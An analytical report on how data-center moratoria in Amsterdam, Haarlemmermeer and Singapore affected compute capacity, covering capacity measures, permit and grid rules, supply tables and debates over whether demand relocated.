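# Effects of data-center moratoria in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam on compute capacity

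## How data-center capacity is measured and what a moratorium restricts

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses servers, storage and network equipment, along with the cooling and backup power they need. Companies use data centers to run websites, cloud software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. A data-center moratorium temporarily stops new data centers from getting permits, land or grid connections. Some governments declare one in law, while elsewhere a city or grid operator has the same effect by rejecting new applicants. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands each restricted new data centers at some point between 2019 and 2025 because of concerns about power, land and climate. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed a freeze on AI data centers.

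What a moratorium does to computing capacity depends a good deal on how far along each project is when the stop arrives.

### From a plot of land to full load

A developer secures a site, applies for planning permission and asks the grid operator for a connection. The last two steps often overlap. EirGrid, which runs Ireland's national transmission grid, sets out its connection rules in *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026). A developer must submit a valid planning application before the first mandatory meeting with EirGrid, and must hold full permission, clear of any court challenge, before accepting a grid offer. EirGrid takes about seven and a half months to make an offer after receiving a complete connection application, or up to eighteen months if the power plants that the developer must nominate alongside the data center have only just applied for their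 own connections.

The wait for the connection itself can be far longer. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025), put it at two to ten years across the European Union. It put the average at seven to ten years in the five traditional hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, which the industry calls FLAP-D. Euronews (2026), citing a report by the think tank Interface, put the wait at thirteen years in the most congested of these hubs.

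The IEA allows one to two years to build a typical data center, whereas a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large American AI sites by satellite, assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. The biggest campuses open in phases. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, roughly the use of a million US homes, ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

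A new data center opens well below full load. According to the IEA, a finished site may take several years to fill with servers, and even then the servers seldom draw their rated maximum.

### Where each kind of restriction acts

A land stop comes first in this sequence. The public body that owns or zones the land stops releasing plots for data centers. Developers without a plot then have nothing to apply for, but those who already hold one can continue.

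A permit stop applies one step later, when a local authority refuses or suspends planning applications. It blocks developers who own land but have no planning permission, and it normally does not affect existing permits.

A connection limit restricts grid contracts, so a project with land and planning permission may still never get power. Under EirGrid's current rules, an application cannot proceed if the site is in a constrained area, meaning a part of the grid that the operator judges unable to take more large users. When EirGrid first restricted connections, however, RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that projects with connection agreements could go ahead even if they were unfinished.

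A size limit also works through planning permission, but it applies only to sites above a threshold. Dutch law, for instance, defines a hyperscale data center (a very large site, usually for one cloud company) as one that covers more than 10 hectares and draws at least 70 megawatts. Developers can avoid a size limit by building just under the threshold or by presenting one large project as several small ones. EirGrid, whose requirements change at 10 MVA, forbids such "project splitting".

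All these measures stop projects from entering the queue or advancing in it. They do not shut down running servers, and they usually spare the contracted pipeline, meaning projects that already hold permits or grid contracts but have not yet opened or reached full load. A developer who signed the day before a moratorium began might open two years later and keep filling the halls for several more years. Capacity can therefore keep rising well into a moratorium, even one with no exemptions, and the shortfall in capacity from a short moratorium may be clearest in the years after it ends.

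### Megawatts, megavolt-amperes and gigawatt-hours

Reports of a city's "capacity" draw on several measures, taken at different points along the same cable.

Connection capacity is the maximum power a site is allowed to draw from the grid. Engineers state it in megavolt-amperes (MVA) because cables and transformers must carry all the current, including the part that does no useful work. That part is small in data centers, so one MVA is roughly one megawatt (MW). IT capacity, also stated in megawatts, is the power the site can deliver to its computing equipment after supplying cooling and other overheads.

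A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A site with no overheads would have a PUE of 1. Most of the variation in PUE comes from cooling. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of electricity use at efficient hyperscale sites and over 30% at less efficient company-owned ones. Epoch AI estimates that total power at large AI sites is about 1.3 times IT power. At that ratio, a 100 MVA connection supports about 77 MW of computing equipment. An operator who lowered the PUE to 1.15 could run about 87 MW without a new grid contract.

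Metered consumption, in gigawatt-hours (GWh), is the electricity that data centers actually used over a period. A year has 8,760 hours and a gigawatt-hour is 1,000 megawatt-hours, so

$$\text{average MW} = \frac{\text{annual GWh}}{8.76}$$

Most customers' demand varies widely around such an average between day and night, but data centers' demand is much steadier. Based on an analysis of their consumption, EirGrid's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland* models their demand as flat through the day and the same on weekends as on weekdays.

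A hypothetical site with a 100 MVA connection and a PUE of 1.25 has an IT capacity of 80 MW. If customers have filled half the halls and their servers draw 60% of rated power, the computing load is 24 MW. The whole site then draws 30 MW, or about 263 GWh over a year, if the PUE holds at part load, which is an optimistic assumption. A newspaper could accurately describe this site as 100, 80 or 30 MW, depending on whether it reports the connection, the IT capacity or the actual draw.

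Figures for Ireland's data centers vary with what is measured. EirGrid and SONI's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035* (SONI is EirGrid's counterpart in Northern Ireland) reports that data centers and similar technology sites in Ireland held contracts for about 2,400 MVA in mid-2025, but their actual demand in 2024 was 959 MVA. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) put data centers' metered consumption in 2024 at 6,973 GWh, an average of 796 MW. Timing probably explains part of the difference between 959 and 796, because demand rises through the year and the annual average is therefore below the December level. The average for the last quarter was about 829 MW. The figures also cover different sites, since EirGrid and SONI include some technology sites that are not data centers and count small data centers on lower-voltage lines as industrial demand.

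Metered electricity figures depend on what statisticians count as a data center. For *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, statisticians at Ireland's CSO searched around 2.6 million meters for operators' names, business parks and unusually heavy users, because the meter records do not label data centers and there is no agreed definition. A new site may at first use too little electricity to meet the search thresholds, in which case it is added later through a revision. Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands' electricity* covers only connections where the data center is the main activity, which excludes the server rooms of universities and hospitals.

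The figures that newspapers quote most come from property firms, and they differ in whether they include data centers that cloud companies build for themselves. CBRE's *Europe Data Centres* (2026) gives each city's newly rented space and vacancy only for colocation, meaning data centers whose operators rent space and power to other companies, but its city-by-city count of new supply also includes self-built sites. CBRE expects self-built sites to reach 4.3 of Europe's 13 gigawatts by the end of 2026. About 70% of that self-built capacity is in four countries, including Ireland and the Netherlands, so colocation figures can leave out much of the capacity in places where the restrictions applied. Knight Frank's *Data Centres* combines colocation and self-built sites under "live IT capacity". For operators who sell wholesale, CBRE's supply count also includes some "shell" space, meaning a weatherproof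 building with a power supply but no fitted halls. For operators who sell in smaller units, it counts only halls that are ready for equipment.

### Four possible outcomes

A restriction can end in any of four ways, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Outcome | IT capacity in the restricted area | Metered consumption there | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops | Flat after the contracted pipeline runs out | Flat after the sites have filled | No matching rise in other places |
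| Existing sites fill up or get upgrades | Flat, or slightly up as PUE falls | Still rising | Falling vacancy, about the same number of sites |
| Projects move | Flat | Flat or slowing | Companies that failed to get in build elsewhere instead |
| Capacity returns by exemption | Rising again after a gap | Rising later still | Permits or grid contracts dated after the stop began |

These outcomes can occur together, and some are easy to confuse. A new building that opens three years into a moratorium may have been allowed by an exemption or by a contract signed before the stop, and only the date of the permit or contract shows which. Rising use of existing sites is easier to spot. Statistics Netherlands found that the number of Dutch data centers using more than 10 GWh a year had stayed at about 45 while their total consumption kept growing. This is consistent with rising use of existing sites,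 but it does not explain why the number of large sites did not increase. In tight markets, figures for newly rented space are a poor guide to current demand. CBRE traced about 77% of the space taken up in the FLAP-D cities in the first half of 2026 to deals that customers had signed in earlier years.

Relocation, meaning capacity built in one place because a restriction blocked it in another, is the hardest of the four to establish. It is feasible for some work. Qu and colleagues modeled companies putting new data centers where power is plentiful and sending the computing there over fiber-optic cable, and found that more than 95% of the capacity otherwise stuck waiting for a connection could come online in 2030. But their result assumes an optimizing planner. Some services need a fast response, and CBRE observes that large cloud and AI customers want their computing near either an existing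 cloud region or a user's production site. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) points out that companies choose sites for land, water, labor and fiber as well as power, so growth in a neighboring market is weak evidence by itself. A convincing case needs more specific evidence, such as a company that lost a project in one city and announced a similar one nearby, or customers who say they would have preferred the first location.

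### What would have happened anyway

The claim that a moratorium reduced a city's capacity by 200 MW rests on an estimate of what would have been built without it, which nobody can observe. That estimate is unusually hard to make for these years. From 2020, the pandemic moved work, schooling and shopping online but also delayed construction. The AI boom then increased demand. In Europe, CBRE counted 420 MW of capacity sold to specialist AI cloud companies in the first half of 2026, up from 89 MW a year earlier. A city could therefore have built more under a moratorium in 2024 than it did without one in 2018, and still have missed a large share of the growth it would otherwise have had.

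Grid shortages cause a worse problem because they are often the reason for the moratorium. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) describes several jurisdictions that stopped new data centers while grid operators worked through a backlog of requests, and estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Where the grid has no spare capacity, a formal ban may change little, since the projects would have waited anyway. Grid congestion also drives developers away without a ban. *Grids for data centres*, by the energy think tank Ember, describes companies leaving the established European hubs for places where they can connect sooner.

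Comparing a restricted city with other cities helps estimate the capacity it lost, but the comparison has limits. Global growth is too high a benchmark for a European city because, according to the IEA, Europe's data-center market grew at about half the global rate in the decade to 2024. Other FLAP-D cities are closer matches, but Ember judges that Frankfurt's grid operators have effectively shut out new data centers as well. If a comparison city takes in projects that the restricted city turned away, the gap between the two overstates the loss, because the same megawatts both reduce the restricted city's growth and add to the other city's.

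Adding up blocked announcements can overstate the capacity lost to a moratorium, because companies announce more than they build and sometimes propose the same project in several places. The IEA estimates that Europe's announced pipeline equals about 130% of its installed capacity, but expects capacity to grow by only 70% between 2024 and 2030. Some of the remaining projects will open after 2030, and others will never open, with or without a moratorium.

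### Why megawatts do not measure computing

A megawatt of IT capacity can power storage, ordinary processors or AI chips, which do very different amounts and kinds of work. Chips also improve, so a megawatt of new equipment in 2026 does far more computing than a megawatt of new equipment did in 2019. A city whose capacity in megawatts did not change might still have gained a lot of computing power if operators replaced their servers, or little if they kept the old ones.

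Epoch AI tries to measure computing capacity directly. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, so an idle chip counts the same as a busy one. By late 2025, buyers worldwide had received chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s, and 13 large American campuses held about 2.5 million of those H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then uses chip types and efficiency trends to estimate its computing performance. It warns that true cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half what its model gives, although the estimates were much closer for the few sites with known figures. When the database opened in November 2025, it covered only American sites, so it had no estimates for Singapore, Dublin or Amsterdam.

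## Amsterdam stops new permits in 2019, and other European cities grow faster

On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, announced that they would stop approving new data centers for a year. Their councils had voted for the stop the day before, using a *voorbereidingsbesluit*, or preparatory decision, which lets a Dutch council freeze the existing situation while it writes a new zoning plan. Haarlemmermeer's official notice, *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), applied the stop to the whole municipality. Officials had to put building applications on hold, and owners could not change the use of land or buildings.

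The two municipalities said in a press release, translated by the trade news site DCD, that data centers took up a lot of space and put a heavy load on the grid, and that the municipalities had hardly any control over where they were built. Amsterdam also wanted operators to give away their waste heat to warm homes. The Dutch Data Center Association, the operators' trade body, replied that its members already offered the heat for free but that the city lacked the pipes to carry it.

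The complaint about control had a legal basis. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2020) explains in its later policy that the zoning plans for almost all its business parks implicitly allowed data centers. Grid operators were also legally required to supply them, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. A municipality therefore had few grounds for refusing a developer who bought a plot on a business park. Data centers already used about 18% of Haarlemmermeer's electricity, and developers planned another 697 MVA of connections there, of which 195 MVA were firm.

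### What the stop left alone

*The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (Dutch Data Center Association, 2019) told the industry that the halt did not affect current or pending permits and projects in Amsterdam. That fits the official notice if the hold applied only to applications filed after the vote. In the fall of 2020, Haarlemmermeer had 18 data centers in operation and five still under construction.

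Nearby municipalities such as Almere, Haarlem, Diemen and Aalsmeer also stayed open. But Amstelveen, just south of Amsterdam, adopted rules refusing any stand-alone data center (Gemeente Amstelveen, 2021). Edgar van Essen, head of the local operator Switch Datacenters, told DCD in 2024 that the two municipalities made up less than 20% of Amsterdam, and that American investors had read the headlines and wrongly concluded that the whole area was closed. His 20% cannot refer to data centers, because the great majority of new sites and applications were in the two municipalities, according to Haarlemmermeer's notice.

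### The rules of 2020

The municipalities had planned to finish a new policy by the end of 2019. About half a year into the stop, Computable reported that they were still not approving new building plans and needed more time. They published drafts in the summer of 2020. Haarlemmermeer's council adopted its policy on October 22 and Amsterdam's followed in December, which is why some accounts say the stop lasted twelve months and others say eighteen.

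Amsterdam's council chose the lowest of the growth options before it, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2026): an average of 67 MVA of new connection capacity a year, or 670 MVA by 2030. Data centers could go only into four zones where they already clustered, namely the port, Schinkelkwartier, Amstel III and Science Park. Haarlemmermeer allowed about 70 MVA a year and 750 MVA by 2030, on four business parks, and wanted no hyperscale sites. (SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, gives 550 MVA for Haarlemmermeer, apparently because it leaves out projects that had already applied for permits.)

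New buildings had to reach a PUE of 1.2, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (2020). Amsterdam's draft rules also required operators to offer their waste heat for free and to build their own substation if they drew more than 80 MVA (Computable, 2020). The PUE limit was not much of a change. A spokeswoman for the trade association had told DCD in July 2019 that Amsterdam already required 1.2 for new buildings and 1.3 for existing ones.

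The growth limits were also generous on paper, at a combined 137 MVA a year. At a PUE of 1.2, that supports about 114 MW of computing equipment, 50% more than the Amsterdam market has added in any year since 2016. Stijn Grove, the association's director, said after Amsterdam's vote that growth would in effect be unrestrained.

### What was still barred after 2020

Press accounts conflict on whether the new rules ended the moratorium. DCD wrote in 2024 that it had ended after a year. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reported that the December 2020 vote would effectively extend the suspension of building permits for five more years.

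The city's own documents are closer to DCD's version. In an official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) describes the 2020 policy as leaving room for data centers to open or expand up to 670 MVA, and a newcomer could apply for a site in one of the four zones. Computer Weekly's version reflects the expansions Amsterdam had already agreed to by two large operators, Equinix and Global Switch, which would take up nearly all the permitted construction until 2025. The city's figures support this, since 67 MVA a year comes to 335 MVA over five years, and the city counted about 350 MVA of projects under way in 2023. Newcomers were therefore not banned, but they faced a long queue for the yearly allowance.

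Outside the zones, the policy ruled out data centers that the law often still allowed. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters Amsterdam 2020* (2023) acknowledges that the policy's legal force was "not entirely certain and watertight" (in translation). Amsterdam had more than 450 zoning plans, and the city could not rule out that some still gave owners the right to build or enlarge a data center. A provincial rule of November 2020 restricted new zoning plans but did not affect these existing rights. Haarlemmermeer's policy had the same gap. Its council wrote that the designated areas, the ban on new sites elsewhere and the growth limit for each area would become legally binding only in a second step, at least three years later. Until then, SDIA notes, a developer could still build wherever the zoning plan already allowed it, subject to landscaping and sustainability criteria.

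From late 2020 until Amsterdam began closing to new applications in November 2023, the two municipalities did more to steer data centers than to bar them. The rules gave them firm grounds to refuse a project if it needed a zoning change, but much weaker grounds otherwise.

### Why supply rose during the stop

The market grew through the permit stop and for a year after it. Dutch Data Center Association (2021) put new supply in 2020 at 51 MW and quoted a CBRE forecast of 71 MW for 2021. The second-quarter edition of CBRE's *European Data Centres* (2025) gives higher figures for both years, 57 MW for 2020 and 75 MW for 2021, with 2021 the highest of any year from 2016 on. New supply then fell to 11 MW in 2022, rose to 62 MW in 2023 and fell to 0.5 MW in 2024.

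Projects already under contract explain the capacity added in 2020 and 2021. Construction takes one to two years, so the halls that opened in 2020, and probably most of those that opened in 2021, had their permits before July 2019. The lack of new permits in 2019 and 2020 should have reduced new capacity around 2022, and the 11 MW added that year is consistent with this. But a single weak year is weak evidence in a market this size, because one large building that opens in January instead of November can shift half a year's supply into the next year. Multi-year averages are less sensitive to such timing, and Amsterdam added about 51 MW a year both from 2016 to 2019 and from 2020 to 2023.

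New data centers were also slow to open after the stop ended. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Beschikbare ontwikkelruimte voor datacenters* (2025), a public register of the remaining room for growth, lists a 45 MVA project whose developer applied for a permit in July 2021 and received it in December 2022. With construction time added, such a project would open in 2024 or 2025 at the earliest. Some of the gap in 2024 may therefore be a delayed effect of the stop and of the new regime's slow start.

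The growth limit itself seems to have held back very little inside the city of Amsterdam. According to Liander, the regional grid operator, data centers' contracted power rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, and their highest recorded draw rose from about 50 to 100 MW. New contracts therefore added roughly 6 MW a year, compared with the 67 MVA the policy allowed. The comparison is rough because operators can also connect directly to the national high-voltage grid, and a connection can be larger than the power its owner has contracted. Gemeente Amsterdam also reports, based on answers it gave in 2022, that it had received no building plans since the policy began beyond those it already knew of. Either the queue, the grid or the city's reputation kept newcomers away.

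### Did demand leave for other cities?

In its 2024 market report, which DCD quotes, the trade association wrote that the moratorium had caused international demand to drop strongly and move elsewhere in Europe, above all demand for wholesale space (whole halls or buildings let to one customer). Andrew Jay of CBRE told DCD that the moratorium "really knocked the wind out of Amsterdam's sails". Cushman & Wakefield (2025), a property broker, names Paris as the main beneficiary. Paris had grown 32% in a year and had 1,040 MW in its pipeline, compared with 444 MW in Amsterdam.

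The table gives new colocation supply in the five main European markets, in megawatts. Nearly all the figures come from CBRE. The third-quarter edition of its *European Data Centres* (2025) contains the Dublin series and the forecasts for 2025. CBRE sells its full data to subscribers, and its free reports omit some figures for Frankfurt, London and Paris. The last column fills in some of the missing figures by subtracting Amsterdam, and Dublin where CBRE included it, from the published totals. The 2019 total comes from Alsop's *Europe's leading data centre markets prepare for a torrent of new supply* (2020), and the 2020 and 2021 totals come from CBRE's *European Data Centre Market On Track To Deliver Record Supply* (2021).

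| Year | Amsterdam | Dublin | Frankfurt | London | Paris | Frankfurt, London and Paris together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 17 | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 71 | 0 | – | – | – | about 247 |
| 2020 | 57 | 28 | – | – | – | under 140 |
| 2021 | 75 | 7 | – | – | – | about 320 (forecast) |
| 2022 | 11 | 34 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 62 | 87 | over 82 | 82 | over 82 | over 246 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 62 | – | – | – | about 312 |
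| 2025 (forecast) | 31 | 89 | 227 | 193 | 84 | 504 |
| Year to March 2026 | 64 | – | about 220 | – | 85 | – |

The five cities added 647 MW in 2025, slightly more than the forecast 623 MW, according to the first-quarter edition of CBRE's *European Data Centres* (2026). CBRE expects them to add 496 MW in 2026. The last row overlaps with 2025 and comes from w.media's *FLAP-D markets plagued by grid constraints and moratoriums* (2026), which summarizes a CBRE report. The 64.3 MW that the article gives as Amsterdam's total makes sense only as the year's increase, since 11% growth in a market of roughly 600 MW is about that much. Amsterdam added 9 MW between April and September 2025, so about 55 MW must have opened in the following six months.

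In the first year of the stop, new supply fell by a fifth in Amsterdam, compared with 2019, and by more than 40% in Frankfurt, London and Paris combined. CBRE attributed the declines to the pandemic, which delayed openings and deals to later quarters. By September 2020, the four cities had added only 78 MW. In 2021, Amsterdam accounted for about a fifth of the four cities' expected new supply, roughly the same share as in 2019. It fell behind in 2022, and in 2024 it added almost nothing while the other three cities added more than 300 MW.

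That timing is compatible with relocation. A customer who turned away from Amsterdam in late 2019 and signed for a new building in Paris or Frankfurt would have added to supply there around 2022. But some of the growth elsewhere began too early to be relocation from Amsterdam. *2019 European colocation take-up surpasses 200MW* (Alsop, 2020) reports, from CBRE's data, that Frankfurt accounted for 45% of the space customers took up in the four cities in 2019, its first year in the lead. Frankfurt also had half of the space already let in buildings still under construction. Customers must have agreed to most of this before the Dutch announcement in July.

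Customer take-up in Amsterdam also suggests that demand did not drop sharply. Customers took up an average of 39 MW a year from 2016 to 2019 and 58 MW a year from 2020 to 2023. The 2023 total of 103 MW was the highest since at least 2016. Take-up includes deals signed in earlier years, but such a high total four years after the stop must include many deals signed after it began. Take-up fell to 10 MW in 2024, when there was almost no new space left to rent.

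Even so, part of the market may have left. Jay put hyperscale cloud companies, which want large blocks of space, at 85% to 90% of new capacity in a typical quarter. In mid-2025 Amsterdam's vacancy rate was 9.5%, above the 7% average for the five cities. If the empty space was in small, scattered rooms, a cloud company that needed 30 MW would have had to go elsewhere, while smaller customers could still find space in Amsterdam. This is the most plausible form of the association's claim, which singles out wholesale demand. But neither the association nor the brokers name a company that gave up a project in Amsterdam because of the 2019 stop and built it in another city, so nobody can estimate how many megawatts moved.

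Planned projects also suggest, though only weakly, that other European cities grew faster than Amsterdam. DC Byte's *Rate of data centre market growth in APAC exceeds EMEA for 2021* highlights large development announcements in Paris (287 MW of new supply), Frankfurt (145 MW) and London (105 MW), but not Amsterdam. DC Byte, a market research firm, includes planned and early-stage projects in supply, so its figures do not belong in the table. According to the firm's page *Amsterdam*, the 2019 moratorium curtailed growth, and development resumed at a slower rate after 2020 as other markets offered strong alternatives.

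Data from more European markets don't settle the question either. According to CBRE, AI and cloud projects that cannot get power in Dublin are ending up in Milan and Madrid. Yet the ten smaller European markets it tracks added less capacity in 2025 (212 MW) than in 2024 (276 MW), while the five main hubs added far more. By mid-2026, CBRE saw demand moving to places outside the main hubs where power was easier to get and often cheaper. This shift is away from crowded grids in general, including those in Frankfurt and London.

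Dublin is a poor comparison because the table leaves out most of its capacity. CBRE counts about 313 MW of colocation capacity added there from 2016 to September 2025. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026), which also counts self-built sites, puts Dublin's live capacity at 1,266 MW in 2025, second only to London among the five cities. It puts Amsterdam at 582 MW and forecasts 30% growth there by 2027, compared with over 70% each in London and Paris, 35% in Frankfurt and 12% in Dublin.

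### Who makes the claim

The association's account of the moratorium has changed with its circumstances. In June 2021, when it wanted to show investors that the Netherlands was open again, it wrote that interest in the Dutch market had "returned quickly". In its survey, 14% of operators called compliance with local rules a key challenge, down from 30% a year earlier. Researchers it worked with had identified plans for 211,000 square meters of new data-center floor space in the Netherlands, more than a third of it outside the Amsterdam region. The association presented this as growth that the moratorium had pushed into other parts of the country. By 2024, when it was fighting new restrictions, it said the moratorium had driven demand to the rest of Europe.

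Both accounts may be partly true, since a national market can recover while large international customers stay away. But most of the expansion planned in 2021 was not built, if the association's statistics cover the same kinds of site as the plans. Those statistics, which Gemeente Amsterdam reprints, show data-center floor space in the whole country growing by 17,000 square meters in two years, from 369,000 in 2021 to 386,000 in 2023. Growth fell from 23% in 2019 to about 2% a year in 2022 and 2023, and by then the slowdown was national.

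The brokers have less reason than the association to attack Dutch rules, because they earn fees in every city, but they are not always accurate about the rules. In one passage on Amsterdam, CBRE cites a ban on sites above 80 MW, which was not in the city's policy. The figure probably comes from the rule that sites above 80 MVA must build their own substation. CBRE mentions the separate national limit for sites of 70 MW or more on the same page.

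Haarlemmermeer itself warned in its 2020 policy that the region would have no alternative site for highly connected data centers for at least seven to ten years, and that companies would move abroad if the region did not meet at least part of the demand. Having imposed the stop, the municipality had no interest in exaggerating the harm it caused, although it did have a new growth policy to justify. The warning was also conditional, and Haarlemmermeer was offering to meet much of the demand by making room for 750 MVA.

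### The grid as a rival explanation

Amsterdam's grid was running out of capacity regardless of the permit stop, so a developer with a permit in 2020 might still have waited years for a connection. The same Haarlemmermeer document reports that customers had already claimed the full capacity of almost every substation in the region, and that grid operators could not meet data-center demand for six to eight years. The operators could not build ahead of demand because the rules did not allow them to invest without near-certainty that customers would use the power.

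In October 2023 TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, declared its network in the province full. Large users could in principle get no new or bigger connections until about 2032. CBRE has since cited power first when explaining the city's slow growth. In *European data centre supply surges as growth expands beyond core markets* (2026), it attributes Amsterdam's 11% growth in the year to March 2026 to power limits and the national rule on large sites. That was the lowest rate of the four cities compared, with Frankfurt at 23% and London at 21%. Voskuil - Geerlings (2026) likewise writes in *European data centre growth is shifting* that power and permitting are driving investment to other European hubs and to Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands.

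The other hubs also had full grids, which limits how much a power shortage can explain. According to w.media's summary, grid upgrades in central Frankfurt are unlikely before the 2030s, and a substation for west London is expected early in that decade. Developers there moved outward, up to 40 kilometers from the center of Frankfurt and into the north of London. South of Paris, developers found former industrial sites with more power. Amsterdam's planned overflow site was Almere, 30 kilometers away, but in 2020 the authorities did not expect its power and fiber to be ready until about 2030.

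## Singapore pauses new data centers, 2019–2022

Singapore stopped new data centers in the same year as Amsterdam, but did it more simply. The state owns most of the island's industrial land and leases it for a few decades at a time, so the government, as landlord, could refuse a data center without first rewriting zoning plans.

Singapore's moratorium on new data centers began in early 2019, when officials "implicitly imposed" it at a closed-door meeting, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore issues data centre construction moratorium*. In February 2021, the minister, Chan Chun Sing, confirmed it in response to a parliamentary question from the opposition member Louis Chua. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the government had paused both the release of State land for data centers and their development on existing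 State land.

The second part of the pause kept operators from getting around the ban on new plots by converting ordinary industrial property. Buildings ready for servers were scarce, and operators had begun trying such conversions, according to *Singapore's data centre market at a crossroads* (2019), a Business Times article by Lynus Pook of the property broker Cushman & Wakefield.

Companies could finish existing projects and any expansions that the government had already authorized, according to DCD's *Google launches third data center in Singapore* (2022). Newcomers seem to have received no exemptions. Duncan (2023) wrote in *APPD Market Report Article*, a market note from the property broker JLL, that government agencies had approved no data-center construction on new or existing sites since 2019.

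The end of the pause is harder to date than its start. In mid-2021, market participants expected it to expire that December. The government finished its review around the turn of the year and opened a pilot competition for new capacity in July 2022. The communications ministry, MCI (2024), therefore describes a three-year pause. But the first awards, totaling about 80 MW, came in 2023, so developers went roughly four years without a new approval.

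### Bigger buildings, not many more of them

The main reason Chan gave Parliament was the growth in data-center capacity, because data centers used a lot of water and electricity. In the previous five years, the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial State land with a total IT capacity of 768 MW, compared with 12 totaling 307 MW in the five years before that. Their average capacity had more than doubled, from about 26 MW to 55 MW. Chan said that Singapore wanted "quality, not quantity". The government later also cited the country's climate commitments.

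The government had helped create this growth. DCD reported in 2018 that the government had promoted high-rise data centers in 2017 to save land. It had also set aside about 13 hectares at Tanjong Kling, in the west of the island, for up to eight data centers with two dedicated substations. Facebook, now Meta, took a large part of that land for an 11-story, 150 MW building, which accounts for up to a fifth of the 768 MW.

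Chua had asked for approvals year by year, but the minister gave only five-year totals, which don't show how closely the approvals were bunched. If the five years ran from 2016 to 2020, the pause covered nearly two of them, and most of the 768 MW must have won approval in about three years. Operators did rush for land shortly before the pause. Pook wrote in March 2019 that Equinix, Digital Realty, ST Telemedia and at least two others had secured plots in the past few months from JTC, the state's industrial landlord.

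Singapore therefore began its pause with an unusually large contracted pipeline. Pook put the country's existing data centers at 400 MW, about half of what the government had approved in those five years.

### What opened during the pause

The Business Times article lists seven projects under construction in March 2019, totaling 298 MW. Twenty months later, well into the pause, Cushman & Wakefield still counted about 249 MW under construction (Fray 2020, *Asia Pacific Data Centre MarketBeats*). The table tracks the larger projects on the Business Times list and several others.

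| Project | IT capacity (MW) | Due date as of March 2019 | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST Telemedia, Loyang | 30 | Mid-2020 | 2021 |
| Digital Realty, Loyang | 50 | Third quarter of 2020 | 2021 |
| Equinix SG5 | – | – | 2021 |
| Google, third site | about 25 (estimate) | Mid-2020 | August 2022 |
| Amazon, Tanjong Kling | – | – | 2023 |
| Meta, Tanjong Kling | 150 | Mid-2022 | Expected in 2023 |
| Google, fourth site | – | – | By June 2024 |

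The Amazon date comes from Baxtel, a directory of data centers. Meta's building was still unfinished in October 2022, when the company described it in *Singapore Data Center* (2022), and Duncan expected it to come online in 2023. Facebook had planned to start with one phase and add the rest in steps of 30 MW, so the full 150 MW would have arrived later.

The projects with a known due date all ran late, Google's third site by about two years. The pandemic is the most likely cause. These delays made the pause less visible, because buildings due in 2020 opened in 2021 and 2022, when fewer would otherwise have opened.

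Most of the projects in the table clearly predate the pause. Google had been developing its third site since 2018, and Facebook announced its building in September of that year. The evidence that Amazon's site and Google's fourth also predate it is indirect. The government's first new awards were still provisional in August 2023, probably too late for either site to have come from them. Google's fourth site may be large. Inquirer's *Google’s latest data center raises its investment in Singapore to $5B* (2024) reports that the company's total investment in Singapore rose to $5 billion, from $850 million when the third site opened, although the new total may include servers and other equipment as well as the building.

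The last data centers approved before the pause may have taken even longer. The Singaporean company Keppel finished the structure of another data center in March 2024 (Caillavet, 2024, *Keppel Tops Out Second of Three Data Centres at Singapore Campus*), which is also too soon after the 2023 awards for a building started from scratch.

### Does 1.4 gigawatts count the same thing as 1,000 megawatts?

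Official figures suggest that capacity grew by 40% or more between 2021 and 2024 and then stopped growing. Brokers' figures are lower throughout and cover different sets of data centers.

| Date | Compiled by | Capacity (MW) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 451 Research | 326 | Sites shared by several customers, measured by backup power |
| March 2019 | Cushman & Wakefield | 400 | Singapore's data-center "footprint" |
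| Mid-2021 | CBRE | 478 | Colocation not tied to one telecom company |
| 2021 | Government | about 1,000 | "Available IT capacity" at more than 70 sites |
| August 2023 | Cushman & Wakefield | 917 | Capacity in operation |
| May 2024 | Government | 1,400 | "Computing capacity" at more than 70 sites |
| Mid-2025 | Cushman & Wakefield | about 1,000 | Capacity in operation |
| February 2026 | Government | over 1,400 | "Total data centre capacity" at more than 70 sites |

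The first official figure is in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). The second is in *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*, from the government's Economic Development Board (EDB), and the third is in a reply to Parliament by MDDI (2026), the digital ministry. The three figures are worded differently, and none is defined. The first two seem to mean IT capacity, and the number of sites is the same in all three.

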